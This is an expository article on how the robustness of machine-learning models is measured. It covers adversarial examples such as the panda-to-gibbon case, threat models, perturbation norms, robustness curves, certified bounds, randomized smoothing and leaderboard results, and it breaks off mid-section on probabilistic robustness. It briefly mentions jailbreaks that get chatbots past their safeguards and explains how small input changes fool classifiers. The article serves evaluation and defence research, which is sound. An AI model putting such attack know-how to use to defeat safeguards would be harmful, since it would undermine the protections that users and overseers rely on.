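# Measuring how robust machine-learning systems are: degrees, scores and their limits

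## Robustness as a yes-or-no property, and four ways to give it degrees

A machine-learning system is robust if it keeps working when someone attacks its inputs, when noise or damage corrupts them, or when they come from conditions unlike those of its training. Robustness matters for spam filters, medical image classifiers, the cameras of self-driving cars and chatbots. People treat it both as a yes-or-no property (this filter is robust) and as a matter of degree (this filter is more robust than that one). The second use needs a measure, and researchers have proposed many, which do not all measure the same thing.

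Much of the work on measuring robustness grew out of the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has changed on purpose so that a model gets them wrong. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) recount in *Adversarial Examples* that researchers were fooling spam filters in 2004 by altering the text of emails, and that the term "adversarial example" dates from about ten years later, when the same weakness turned up in deep neural networks.

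The best-known case is a photograph of a panda. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the image classifier GoogLeNet the photograph and a copy in which no pixel value differed from the original by more than 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. A person sees no difference between the two. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the copy "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

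An 8-bit image discards changes smaller than its precision, so there is no good reason for a classifier to respond to them. Goodfellow and colleagues explained the response as the sum of many small changes. If a model computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, shifting each value by at most ε can change the sum by as much as ε × m × n. With 100,000 values, an average weight of 0.01 and an ε of 0.007, the sum can change by 7, even though the change to each pixel is too small to notice.

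Language models have the same problem in a different form. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) includes a question about the average heel height at a cocktail party where three women wear 4-inch heels and three wear 2-inch heels. The answer is 3 inches. When a few stray words, including "twelve blond" and "fig", were scattered through the question, the small model Zephyr-7B-beta answered 3.2, and its working included 12 blondes with 48 inches of heels each. One could object that adding "twelve blond" slightly changes the question, so 3 is no longer clearly the right answer. There is no such doubt about the panda, and this difference matters whenever someone tries to apply a measure designed for images to text.

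### The definition and its parts

Write f for the model, x for an input, y for the correct answer to x, and T(x) for the set of altered inputs that an attacker may submit in place of x. Then:

f is robust at x if f(x′) = y for every x′ in T(x).

A single x′ in T(x) with a wrong answer makes the statement false. (Some authors require only that the answer stay the same, whether or not it was right to begin with.)

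The set T(x) comes from the threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge, permitted changes and resources. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence. The attacker's goal may be to cause any error or a particular one. For example, the maker of a malware detector worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless, but may not care about harmless programs flagged as malicious. The attacker's knowledge ranges from full access to the model's internals ("white-box") to only the answers it returns ("black-box"). The paper argues that full access should be the default, following an old rule of cryptography that a system's security must not depend on keeping its design secret.

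The attacker is usually limited to changes below a certain size, measured by a norm. Three norms are common for images. L0 counts the altered pixels, L2 is the straight-line length of the change, and L-infinity is the largest change to any one pixel. Which of two changes is bigger can depend on the norm. In an image of four pixels, altering one pixel by 0.2 gives an L0 of 1, an L2 of 0.2 and an L-infinity of 0.2. Altering all four by 0.1 gives an L0 of 4, the same L2 of 0.2, and an L-infinity of only 0.1.

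The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change that the threat model allows in the chosen norm. T(x) is then the ball of all x′ at distance at most ε from x. Keeping ε small is meant to ensure that the true answer stays the same, so that any change of label is the model's mistake.

A claim of robustness means almost nothing without a threat model, because either no experiment could refute it or a trivial one does, such as replacing the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. The threat model also limits what counts as a refutation. Carlini and colleagues note that if a defence is claimed to withstand L2 changes of up to 1.5, someone who defeats it with L-infinity changes of under 0.1 has learned something useful about it but has not refuted the claim.

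### The argument that one failure is enough

Many people in computer security would stop at this definition, and they have a good argument. Robustness is what Carlini and colleagues call a "negative goal", meaning that a defence works only if no attack gets past it. Suppose a system fails on one input in a billion. Someone who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure, and will almost certainly report none. That report is accurate enough if the system only ever receives random inputs. But attackers search for an input that fails, and once they find one they can often submit it again or pass it on, so the failure rate for them is then close to one.

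The argument looks even stronger for chatbots. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should refuse, and some kinds of help are dangerous in any conversation. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that developers may be making progress against average-case weaknesses, but that worst-case security has barely improved. They add that rare successes become more dangerous as models become more capable. On this view, a filter that stops 99 attacks in 100 offers little protection, because an attacker can use the one that gets through.

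The argument assumes that an attacker can search for failures with little effort, that a failure will work again once found, and that one success does serious damage. Often at least one of these assumptions is false. Serban and colleagues give the example of a bank whose algorithm decides on loans while an employee checks each decision. The bank can be safe to run even if the algorithm is sensitive to adversarial examples. They also point out that a person who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could cover or remove the sign with less effort than designing a subtle alteration would take. So a model can have a reachable failure without the system being broken. How close the system comes to being broken depends on the effort an attack takes and the damage it does, which both vary by degree.

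A more practical difficulty is that nearly every system fails the strict standard. Rando and colleagues describe robustness to small image perturbations, which they class as a "toy" problem, as still largely unsolved after a decade of work, and they report that most language models produce harmful output under attack. A verdict that is almost always "no" does little to help a buyer choose between two systems, or a developer tell whether this year's version is better than last year's. Rando and colleagues would answer that apparent improvements are hard to trust because the field evaluates its defences so poorly. That is a serious complaint about how well people measure degrees of robustness, but it does not show that robustness has no degrees.

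The definition as stated concerns one input. The obvious way to extend it to a whole model is to require that wherever the model gives some answer, it gives that answer robustly, with the same ε everywhere. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, proves that only answers the model gives always or never can meet this requirement if the realistic inputs form a connected space, meaning that one can morph any realistic image into any other without leaving the realistic ones. Suppose the model labels one realistic image "2" but not another. One can morph the first into the second through realistic images, in steps smaller than ε. Robustness at the first image forces the label "2" on the next, robustness there forces it on the one after, and so on to the last image, which contradicts the assumption that the model does not label it "2".

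Realistic images may not be connected in this way, and Hornischer has a more general theorem that replaces the assumption with four principles about trustworthy behaviour. Letting ε vary from input to input avoids the collapse, but Hornischer thinks this is too weak a requirement because the guaranteed range could be tiny exactly where it matters. He considers a probabilistic notion a promising start on something in between. Practitioners mostly avoid the problem by checking a finite set of test inputs and counting how many pass, which already makes robustness a matter of degree.

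### Four quantities inside the definition

The definition has several fixed parts, and letting one of them vary turns it into a measure. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, say that a model fails at x if some permitted input x′ lies within a distance α of x and changes the model's behaviour by at least β. When α and β are fixed, the model either fails at x or it doesn't. Finding the smallest α or the largest β at which a failure exists gives a number instead. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, reach a similar structure from philosophy of science, in which a target stays stable, within a stated tolerance, while a modifier changes over a stated range. The choice of tolerance depends on the use, so a model that supports clinical decisions should have a smaller tolerance than one that spots emails from fraudulent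 academic publishers.

One measure of robustness is how large a change the model tolerates. For a single input, the adversarial distance is the size of the smallest change that makes the model fail. In symbols, ρ(x) is the smallest value of ‖x′ − x‖ for which f(x′) ≠ y. An input that the model already gets wrong has a distance of zero.

One can also fix the budget ε and measure how often the model fails, which for a set of test inputs is the share with ρ(x) ≤ ε. Robust accuracy is the remaining share. Distance and frequency are closely related, but they can rank two models differently. Suppose model A has an adversarial distance of 4 on four test images and 0.5 on a fifth, while model B has a distance of 2 on all five. The average distance is 3.3 for A and 2 for B, so A looks better by that measure. At a budget of 1, A fails on one image in five and B on none. At a budget of 3, A still fails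 on one in five, but B fails on all five. Under the strict standard, applied to these five images, only B passes at the smaller budget and neither model passes at the larger.

The formula does not include the resources an attack requires. T(x) contains every permitted input, whether an attacker could find it in a second or would need a decade, and Serban and colleagues say that they do not consider limits on the attacker's hardware. To account for these resources, an evaluator fixes the attacker's goal and records the queries to the model, computing time, money or skilled labour needed to reach it. Skilled labour matters a lot for language models, since Rando and colleagues find that the best attacks on them now often come from human experts, whereas automatic search used to be the stronger method against image classifiers.

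A tester can measure robustness without an attacker by recording accuracy at each stage as conditions worsen, such as when fog thickens, a camera lens wears or a hospital buys a new scanner. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance*, McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues (2023) describe robustness as "a continuum in a multivariate space" and look for "graceful degradation", a slow decline rather than a collapse. They object to relying on adversarial distance alone because it only measures where errors begin. Two classifiers may start to make errors at the same level of disturbance, after which one loses a few points of accuracy and the other becomes useless.

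### The engineers' definition, and what the numbers permit

Software engineers have defined robustness as a degree since at least 1990. The shared vocabulary of the standards bodies ISO, IEC and IEEE defines it as the "degree to which" a system or component functions correctly when its inputs are invalid or its environment is stressful. Ladkin (2020), in *Robustness of software*, concludes that the question "is this system robust?" has at most a derivative meaning, and that the proper question is how robust it is.

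Ladkin's interest in the wording came from English court cases about Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch, after the prosecution argued that Horizon was "robust" though not perfect, and that she would have noticed any computer error. In a civil case in 2019, a judge found that Horizon could complete transactions incorrectly and show transactions that had never taken place. According to Ladkin, counsel and judges in the two cases meant several different things by "robust", none of which was the meaning in the standards.

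The engineers' definition allows a perfect score. Established programming methods, correctly applied, can guarantee that invalid input never causes a run-time error, and Ladkin calls such software perfectly robust in the standard sense. The yes-or-no property is then the top of the scale of degrees. Adversarial examples fit the definition less well, because they are usually valid inputs. In a hospital database, a body temperature of 20°C is invalid and the software can reject it, whereas 36 typed in place of 38 is mistaken but valid. The altered panda is also valid, since its format is correct and every pixel lies in the normal range. A newer ISO/IEC definition for AI systems, reproduced on the software-quality site arc42, drops the reference to invalid inputs and defines robustness as the degree to which a system stays correct "under any circumstances". That is broad enough to include the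 panda, but the circumstances are unspecified, so nobody can compute a number from the definition without first supplying a threat model or a list of conditions.

The kinds of statement a well-defined number can support depend on its scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order. Suppose experts grade attacks as easy, moderate or hard, coded 1, 2 and 3. A system with two moderate grades then has the same average as a system with one easy and one hard. If the codes are 1, 2 and 10, the order of the grades is unchanged but the second system scores higher, so the comparison of averages depends on the choice of codes. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, so averages make sense, but the zero is arbitrary, which is why 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C. A ratio scale has a true zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful. Adversarial distance in a fixed norm is on a ratio scale,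 as are the money an attacker spends and the share of inputs on which a model fails. Even on a ratio scale, doubling a measure does not by itself show that a system is twice as robust. A model that gets 60% of attacked inputs right has double the score of one that gets 30% right, but its failure rate is 40% compared with 70%, which is more than half. Similarly, a perturbation twice as large may take an attacker no extra effort to find.

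## The size of the change a model tolerates

Adversarial distance belongs to a single input. A model has a different distance for every picture anyone might show it, so describing the model means describing how those distances vary. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs whose adversarial distance is larger than the budget ε, does this for one budget at a time:

RA(ε) = share of test inputs with ρ(x) > ε

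At a budget of zero this is ordinary accuracy.

### The robustness curve

Plotting robust accuracy against the budget gives a robustness curve. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) proposed reporting the whole curve because the choice of any one budget is somewhat arbitrary. (The paper plots the share of errors, so its curves rise where the ones described here fall.) The curve is one minus the cumulative distribution of the distances, so its height at ε is the share of inputs whose distance is above ε, and its drop between two budgets is the share whose distance lies between them.

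On the same five test images, model A has distances of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 0.5, and model B has a distance of 2 on each. A's curve stays at 100% up to a budget of 0.5, then drops to 80% until it falls to zero at 4. B's curve stays at 100% until it falls to zero at 2.

Published scores usually give a single point on the curve. Readers can't tell from the two models' scores at a budget of 1 that B fails completely at 2, or that four of A's images would survive a perturbation of 3.9. A developer who trains and tests at the same budget can also end up with a model whose distances are barely larger than that budget, and the score will be just as high as if they were much larger.

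The mean distance equals the area under the whole curve, because each of the five images contributes a strip one-fifth high and as long as its distance. For A the area is 0.5 × 100% plus 3.5 × 80%, or 3.3, and for B it is 2. But the mean doesn't show that A has a distance of only 0.5 on one image, and an attacker would look for exactly that image. The mean is also uninformative if any input has no adversarial example, because that input's distance is infinite and makes the mean infinite, however fragile the model is on other inputs.

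When one curve lies above another at every budget, the first model is more robust for that norm and those test inputs, and comparing the models at a single budget or by an average gives the same ranking. When the curves cross, as A's and B's do at a budget of 2, the ranking depends on which budgets matter.

The accuracy curves of real models can also cross as the attack budget grows. In *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, Guo, Gong and colleagues tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network got 94.78% of the unaltered test images right, but only 1.65% under attack with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which is eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest pixel values. A network of the same design with adversarial training, which means training on attacked images, got 92.44% of the unaltered images right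 and 72.35% under attack. The second network is therefore the better choice where attacks are expected, although the first makes fewer mistakes on unaltered images.

### Summaries of the whole curve

McCoppin and colleagues, who object that adversarial distance only marks where errors begin, propose a summary called expected viable performance, or EVP. It is the area under the curve up to the point where accuracy first falls below a threshold τ, the lowest accuracy at which the system is still worth using:

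EVP(τ) = ∫ RA(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to the first ε at which RA(ε) < τ

One example is a machine that reads handwriting to sort mail. If its mistakes cost more than the labour it saves once the error rate passes 5%, then the minimum acceptable accuracy, τ, is 95%. It makes no difference whether the machine would be right 60% or 40% of the time under heavier disturbance, because nobody would run it in either case.

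When the threshold τ is zero, EVP is the mean distance. Raising τ can reverse a ranking. At a threshold of 50%, model A has an EVP of 3.3 and model B has an EVP of 2. At 90%, A stops being viable at a budget of 0.5, so its EVP falls to 0.5, while B's is still 2.

McCoppin and colleagues found the same thing with trained networks. With τ at 70% on CIFAR images, a network adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 0.5 had a higher EVP than networks trained at larger budgets. Training against larger perturbations raised accuracy mostly at budgets where accuracy was already below 70%, and lowered it at small budgets, where the network was still useful. An older measure, which counts all the area above random guessing, would have favoured training at larger budgets.

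The choice of τ therefore matters a lot. Ideally it depends on the consequences of errors in a particular use, as in the mail example. For evaluators who don't know those consequences, McCoppin and colleagues suggest defaults based on the number of classes: 75% for two classes, 25% for ten and 1.7% for a thousand. The last default is hard to reconcile with the idea of viability, since a classifier that is wrong 98 times in 100 has few uses. The defaults mark where a model becomes clearly better than guessing, which is a much weaker requirement than viability.

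EVP also treats all perturbation sizes as equally likely. For natural disturbances, evaluators could instead weight sizes by measured frequency, such as how often fog of a given thickness occurs. But an attacker will use the whole budget if that helps, rather than draw a size at random. For attacks, the average over sizes makes more sense as an expression of the evaluator's uncertainty about the attacker's budget.

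Guo and colleagues plot the model's confidence, instead of its accuracy, against perturbation size. For each image and each perturbation size, they search for the perturbation that most reduces the model's confidence in the true class. The adversarial hypervolume is the area under this curve, averaged over the images. Their confidence scale runs from 1, when the model is certain of the true class, down to 0, when it gives that class no more probability than a uniform guess would (10% if there are ten classes). The measure can therefore distinguish between two models that both keep the right label if one comes closer to losing it.

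Hypervolume mostly agrees with robust accuracy, but not always. The adversarially trained network with a robust accuracy of 72.35% had a hypervolume of 0.7019, whereas another network with a robust accuracy of 60.27% had 0.7502. Guo and colleagues suggest that the network with higher accuracy may do well on easy images at the expense of hard ones, or may be less confident everywhere, which they think could itself be a sign of robustness. If the second explanation is right, a more robust model can have a lower hypervolume, which is a problem for a measure of robustness. The scale is also logarithmic, so a ten-class model that gives the true class a probability of 40% and a wrong class 60% still scores about 0.6, even though it mislabels the image.

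### Two linear classifiers and two norms

Distances, curves and areas all depend on the norm. A linear classifier is the clearest example because one can calculate its adversarial distance exactly. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score, and assigns the label by the sign of the score. The adversarial distance is the size of the smallest change that brings the score to zero.

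Suppose linear classifier A has weights (3, 4) and linear classifier B has weights (5, 0), and at some point A's score is 10 and B's is 8. In the L2 norm, the score changes fastest along the direction of the weights. Each unit of movement in that direction changes the score by the L2 length of the weights, which is √(3² + 4²) = 5 for A and also 5 for B. The distance to the decision boundary is 10/5 = 2.0 for A and 8/5 = 1.6 for B, so A is more robust at this point.

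In the L-infinity norm, an attacker with a budget of t can change each input value by up to t. This shifts A's score by up to 3t + 4t = 7t and B's by up to 5t. The distances are 10/7 ≈ 1.43 for A and 8/5 = 1.6 for B, so B is now more robust.

| Classifier | Weights | Score | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | 10 | 2.0 | 1.43 |
| B | (5, 0) | 8 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

There is no measurement error here that a better test could remove. A relies on both input values, and the L-infinity norm lets an attacker change the second one at no extra charge. B ignores the second value, so the extra freedom is worth nothing. (The panda's label changed for the same reason that A does worse here, except that the photograph has a great many values instead of two.)

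Göpfert and colleagues prove that for any one linear classifier, a change of norm only stretches or compresses the robustness curve. The stretching factor differs between classifiers, which is how A and B can swap places. With curved boundaries, the shape of the robustness curve can change as well. In one of their examples, the boundary is a parabola and all the test points lie at an L2 distance of exactly 1 from it. The L2 curve drops in a single step, while the L-infinity curve for the same points descends in several.

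For an input with d values, the L2 distance is at least as large as the L-infinity distance and at most √d times as large. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the factor can be as high as 55. An L-infinity distance of 8/255, or 0.031, therefore allows an L2 distance anywhere from 0.031 to 1.74. Researchers commonly test CIFAR-10 models at an L2 budget of 0.5, which is well inside that range, so an L-infinity result usually can't show whether a model is robust at that budget. It is a separate question which norm, if any, fits the changes people care about.

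### Bounds from attacks and bounds from proofs

For a deep network there is no formula like the one for linear classifiers. Researchers have to approach the distance from two sides.

If an attack finds a perturbation of size 0.8 that makes the model fail, the adversarial distance is at most 0.8, but the attack may have missed a smaller one. If the attack fails, the model may still be vulnerable, because the attack may have been too weak. Accuracy under attack is therefore always at least as high as true robust accuracy, and many published defences lost most of their apparent robustness once someone tried a better attack.

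*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares models for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, under two attacks with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The stronger attack, AutoAttack, is a standard set of four attack methods. One model scored 48.4% under the weaker attack and another scored 46.0%. Under AutoAttack they scored 42.4% and 43.1%, so their order reversed. The first model's six-point fall came entirely from changing the attack. The final difference between the models is seven images out of the 1,000 tested, so it is weak evidence about which model is better.

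A proof gives a lower bound. If someone proves that no perturbation of size 0.3 or less changes a correct answer, the adversarial distance is greater than 0.3. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and for which such a proof reaches the chosen budget. *LiST* (2026) sets out the resulting order:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

A method that always either proves robustness or finds a counterexample could in principle close the gap. But Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that deciding which of the two holds is NP-complete for common networks, which in practice rules out exact answers for large ones. Most certificates are therefore conservative.

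Many of them rely on a Lipschitz constant, L, which limits how much a model can magnify a change. If the input moves by a distance r, the model's list of scores moves by at most L × r. Let M be the margin between the highest score and the runner-up. In the L2 norm, a movement of L × r can narrow the gap between two scores by at most √2 × L × r, so the label cannot change as long as

r < M / (√2 × L)

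A large margin guarantees little robustness unless L is small. Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network had a margin of 10.2, but changing the image by a distance of about 0.07 was enough to reduce that margin to zero. A network built to have L = 1 had a guaranteed radius of about 0.24 for the same image.

Being robust is different from being certifiable. A linear classifier is trivial to certify, but it may tolerate only tiny changes. A network trained on heavily altered images may be hard to fool even though nobody can prove it. A certificate also guarantees only that the answer stays the same, so a model that is wrong about an image is guaranteed to stay wrong within the certified distance.

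### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new, certifiable classifier from an existing one without needing to know the original's internals. To classify an image, it makes many copies, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value of each copy, and has the original classifier label them all. The new classifier returns the most common label. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed the method as a provable defence and Li and colleagues strengthened the guarantee, but both guarantees understated how robust the new classifier is. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the first tight guarantee.

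Suppose the original model labels noisy copies of an image x "cat" with probability p, where p is more than one half. An attacker then shifts the image by a perturbation δ. The noisy copies shift by the same amount, and the model no longer labels some of them "cat". How far can the attacker shift the image before "cat" loses its majority?

The model's "cat" region contains a share p of the noise around x, but its location is unknown. Cohen and colleagues therefore consider the worst case, the region with share p whose share falls the most when the noise moves by δ. This region is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Only the noise in the direction of δ then matters, and it follows a one-dimensional normal distribution with standard deviation σ.

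Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. For the region to catch a share p of the noise, its boundary has to lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the shift, the boundary is closer by the length of δ, so the probability of "cat" becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

This is more than one half exactly when the expression in the outer brackets is positive, that is, when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). The certified radius is therefore

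R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is 1.16. No L2 perturbation smaller than that can change the smoothed classifier's answer. With more than two classes the formula still holds, because the other labels together have a probability of at most 1 − p. (If one also knows that the runner-up has a probability of at most q, the radius is (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be larger.)

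Cohen and colleagues show that nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone. A particular model may still be more robust than its certificate guarantees, since its real "cat" region is unlikely to be the worst possible one.

The formula needs the true value of p, and a tester can only estimate it from a sample. If n noisy copies all receive the label "cat", p could still be slightly below 1. The chance of n agreements in a row is pⁿ, so with a permitted error rate of α, the most that the tester can claim is that p is at least α^(1/n). This puts a ceiling on the radius:

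R ≤ σ × Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image and an α of 0.001. With σ = 0.5, the largest radius they could certify was about 1.91. With 1,000 copies it would be 1.23, and with ten million only 2.41. This ceiling applies even to a model that labels every possible image "cat" and so has an infinite adversarial distance. When a plot of certified accuracy suddenly drops to zero at some radius, the drop may only reflect the limited number of copies. Sampling was also slow, taking 110 seconds to certify a single ImageNet photograph on their hardware.

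Adding more noise raises the largest radius that can be certified but makes the images harder to recognise. Low-noise models have higher certified accuracy at small radii and high-noise models at large radii, so this is another case where the curves cross. In 2019 the best certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% at an L2 radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0. Cohen and colleagues chose the best noise level for each radius, so these figures come from more than one model. The model used at radius 0.5 classified 67% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 44% for the model used at 3.0.

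The guarantee concerns the label that would win with unlimited samples, but in use the system takes a limited sample and declines to answer if the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may be able to make the vote close enough that the system often declines, though the attacker can't get a wrong label this way.

### Estimated bounds

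The CLEVER score is a well-known attempt to approximate a certificate with less computation. It samples points around an input and measures how steeply the model's scores change at each one to estimate the steepest slope in the neighbourhood. Dividing the margin by that slope gives an estimate of the adversarial distance. If the estimated slope is too low, the estimated distance is too high and may not be a true lower bound.

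Ian Goodfellow, one of the researchers behind the panda example, objected that CLEVER can badly overestimate the distance when a model has gradient masking, meaning that its slopes are a misleading guide to how its answers change. Suppose a model rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before computing its scores. The scores then form a staircase that is flat almost everywhere. Nearly all the sampled slopes are zero, so the estimated distance is enormous, even if the next step is a hundredth away and changes the label. McCoppin and colleagues report cases in which attacks succeeded and the CLEVER score failed to reflect it. CLEVER is a useful rough indication, but it gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance.

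Methods meant to provide proofs have a similar problem. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes networks trained with a penalty for exceeding a Lipschitz constant of 0.032. On CIFAR-10, 95% of the sampled pairs of points exceeded it anyway, and the average was about 2.5 times the intended value. A radius calculated from 0.032 would have been too large by at least that factor. The paper therefore says that the radius is not certified and presents its robustness results as purely empirical.

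Software errors can have the same effect. Brau and colleagues describe an audit in which researchers formally verified a certification program and found exploitable flaws in the reference code of an earlier one. In one demonstration, the flawed code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a distance of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance. Brau and colleagues also warn that a common way of calculating Lipschitz constants approaches the true value from below, so stopping the calculation early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large.

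### RobustBench and certified accuracy in 2026

RobustBench is the main public record of robust accuracy for images. This leaderboard tests models with AutoAttack and accepts results from attacks that outsiders design for a particular model. Its scores are upper bounds on robust accuracy, which anyone may lower by finding a stronger attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard in July 2026.

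| Images and budget | Models | Mean robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Same model, unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 62.12% | 78.80% |

The rows have different budgets, norms and images, so 87.28% isn't necessarily a better result than 75.28%. Within a row, the last two columns are two points on one robustness curve. Bunzel complains that papers rarely compare the last column with what an ordinary model achieves, which is 99.5% for the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model and 91% for the best ImageNet one. The robust models lose between 3.5 and 17.5 points of accuracy on average, depending on the row, compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.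 Bunzel deliberately doesn't combine this loss and the gain in robustness into one score, arguing that any such combination hides information.

Progress on the CIFAR-10 L-infinity test has been slow. The record rose from 70.69% to 71.07% in 2023, and *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) raised it to 74%. The current record of 75.28% also dates from 2024, though Brau and colleagues still gave 74% as the best in October 2026. The newest model on the leaderboard is from 2024, so the figures may reflect a decline in submissions as much as what is possible in 2026.

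Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how far existing methods could go by training networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial data and extrapolating from the results. In their extrapolation, robust accuracy levelled off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors available at the time. In a small study, people also classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because roughly one in ten no longer looked like the object it was labelled as. If that is right, 100% isn't a sensible target for changes up to this size, and 75% is closer to the practical maximum than it appears.

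Certified accuracy has advanced mainly in the L2 norm. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomized smoothing and networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant as the leading methods for this norm. The Lipschitz approach needs only one run of the model per image and has no sampling error, but for years it worked only for small networks, mostly with 32 million parameters or fewer. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built Lipschitz networks with one to two billion parameters. At an L2 radius of 1, these networks improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks.

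These results are hard to compare with the L-infinity scores on RobustBench, because an L2 certificate covers an L-infinity budget only if its radius reaches the corners of the L-infinity cube. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the radius must be 1.74. Randomized smoothing with σ = 0.5 can barely certify this, and only if more than 99.97% of the noisy copies get the same label. For ImageNet at 4/255, with 224 × 224 pixel images, the radius must be 6.1, about twice the largest radius in Cohen and colleagues' 2019 results. Only 12% of images passed at that smaller radius.

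Lipschitz certificates mostly don't extend to language models, which depend on a component called attention. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, and Brau and colleagues know of no attention-based model with certified radii comparable to those of conventional image networks. They describe a first step for text classifiers, which measures the radius as the number of edits to the input that are guaranteed not to change the label.

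## How often a system fails

Adversarial distance measures how far away the nearest failure is, but not how common failures are. Two photographs can have the same adversarial distance even if adding random camera noise causes errors on half the copies of one and almost none of the other.

Probabilistic robustness measures this frequency. The tester first chooses a distribution D of perturbations, for example one that shifts each pixel value by a random amount between −ε and ε. The probabilistic robustness of a model f at an input x with correct answer y is then

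PR(x) = probability that f(x + δ) = y, for a random δ from D

The failure probability is 1 − PR(x), and averaging PR(x) over many inputs gives a score for the whole model. Unlike the strict definition, this measure counts errors in proportion to how often they occur. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, surveyed 15 papers on estimating such probabilities, most of them about image classifiers. (Randomized smoothing also uses random noise, but in order to prove a distance.)

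The idea of estimating how often a network fails came partly from frustration with formal verification, which tries to prove that a network never violates some property. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. Such a network will almost certainly make some errors, and even if it made none, it would probably be too large for anyone to prove this. The manufacturer still has to decide whether the car is safe enough to sell, and an estimate of how often the network fails is more useful for that than knowing only that it can fail.

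### Estimating rare failures

The simplest way to estimate a system's failure probability is to draw random perturbations and count the errors. This works well when the probability is 1% but badly when it is one in a billion. A tester who sees no failures in n independent draws can say with 95% confidence only that the failure probability is below about 3/n, so showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion draws without a failure.

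Webb and colleagues use multi-level splitting, a method from 1951 that breaks one rare event into a chain of common ones. The method needs a measure of how close the network is to failing. For a classifier, this can be the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right class, which is negative while the answer is correct and zero at the decision boundary.

The method draws, say, 10,000 random inputs and keeps the 1,000 closest to failure. The cut-off is the distance from failure of the farthest input it keeps. It copies the kept inputs until there are 10,000 again, then moves each copy around at random, rejecting any move that takes it further from failure than the cut-off. It repeats these steps, with a new cut-off each round, until the cut-off reaches zero. Each round keeps a tenth of the inputs, so if this takes nine rounds, the failure probability is about one in a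 billion.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts from six numbers whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had shown that 172 of the 500 properties to be checked could be violated. Plain random sampling, with ten billion samples per property, found no violations for eight of the properties that are violated most rarely. Splitting found violations of all 172, and a typical run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for random sampling.

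Splitting can't prove that a failure probability is zero. It stops when the estimate falls below a chosen threshold, which in one experiment was e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹. Nobody could check a probability that small by using the system. The figure makes more sense as a volume, the share of the permitted region where the network is wrong, and changes in that volume can still be informative. In the same experiment, the network was learning to resist L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.1 on images of handwritten digits. Errors at a budget of 0.2 became rarer as training went on, but errors at 0.3 started becoming more common after about 20 passes through the data.

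### Tolerating a small share of failures

An average over inputs hides how the failures are spread. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, therefore set a tolerance ρ for each input and count the inputs that meet it:

ProbAcc(ρ) = share of inputs with failure probability at most ρ

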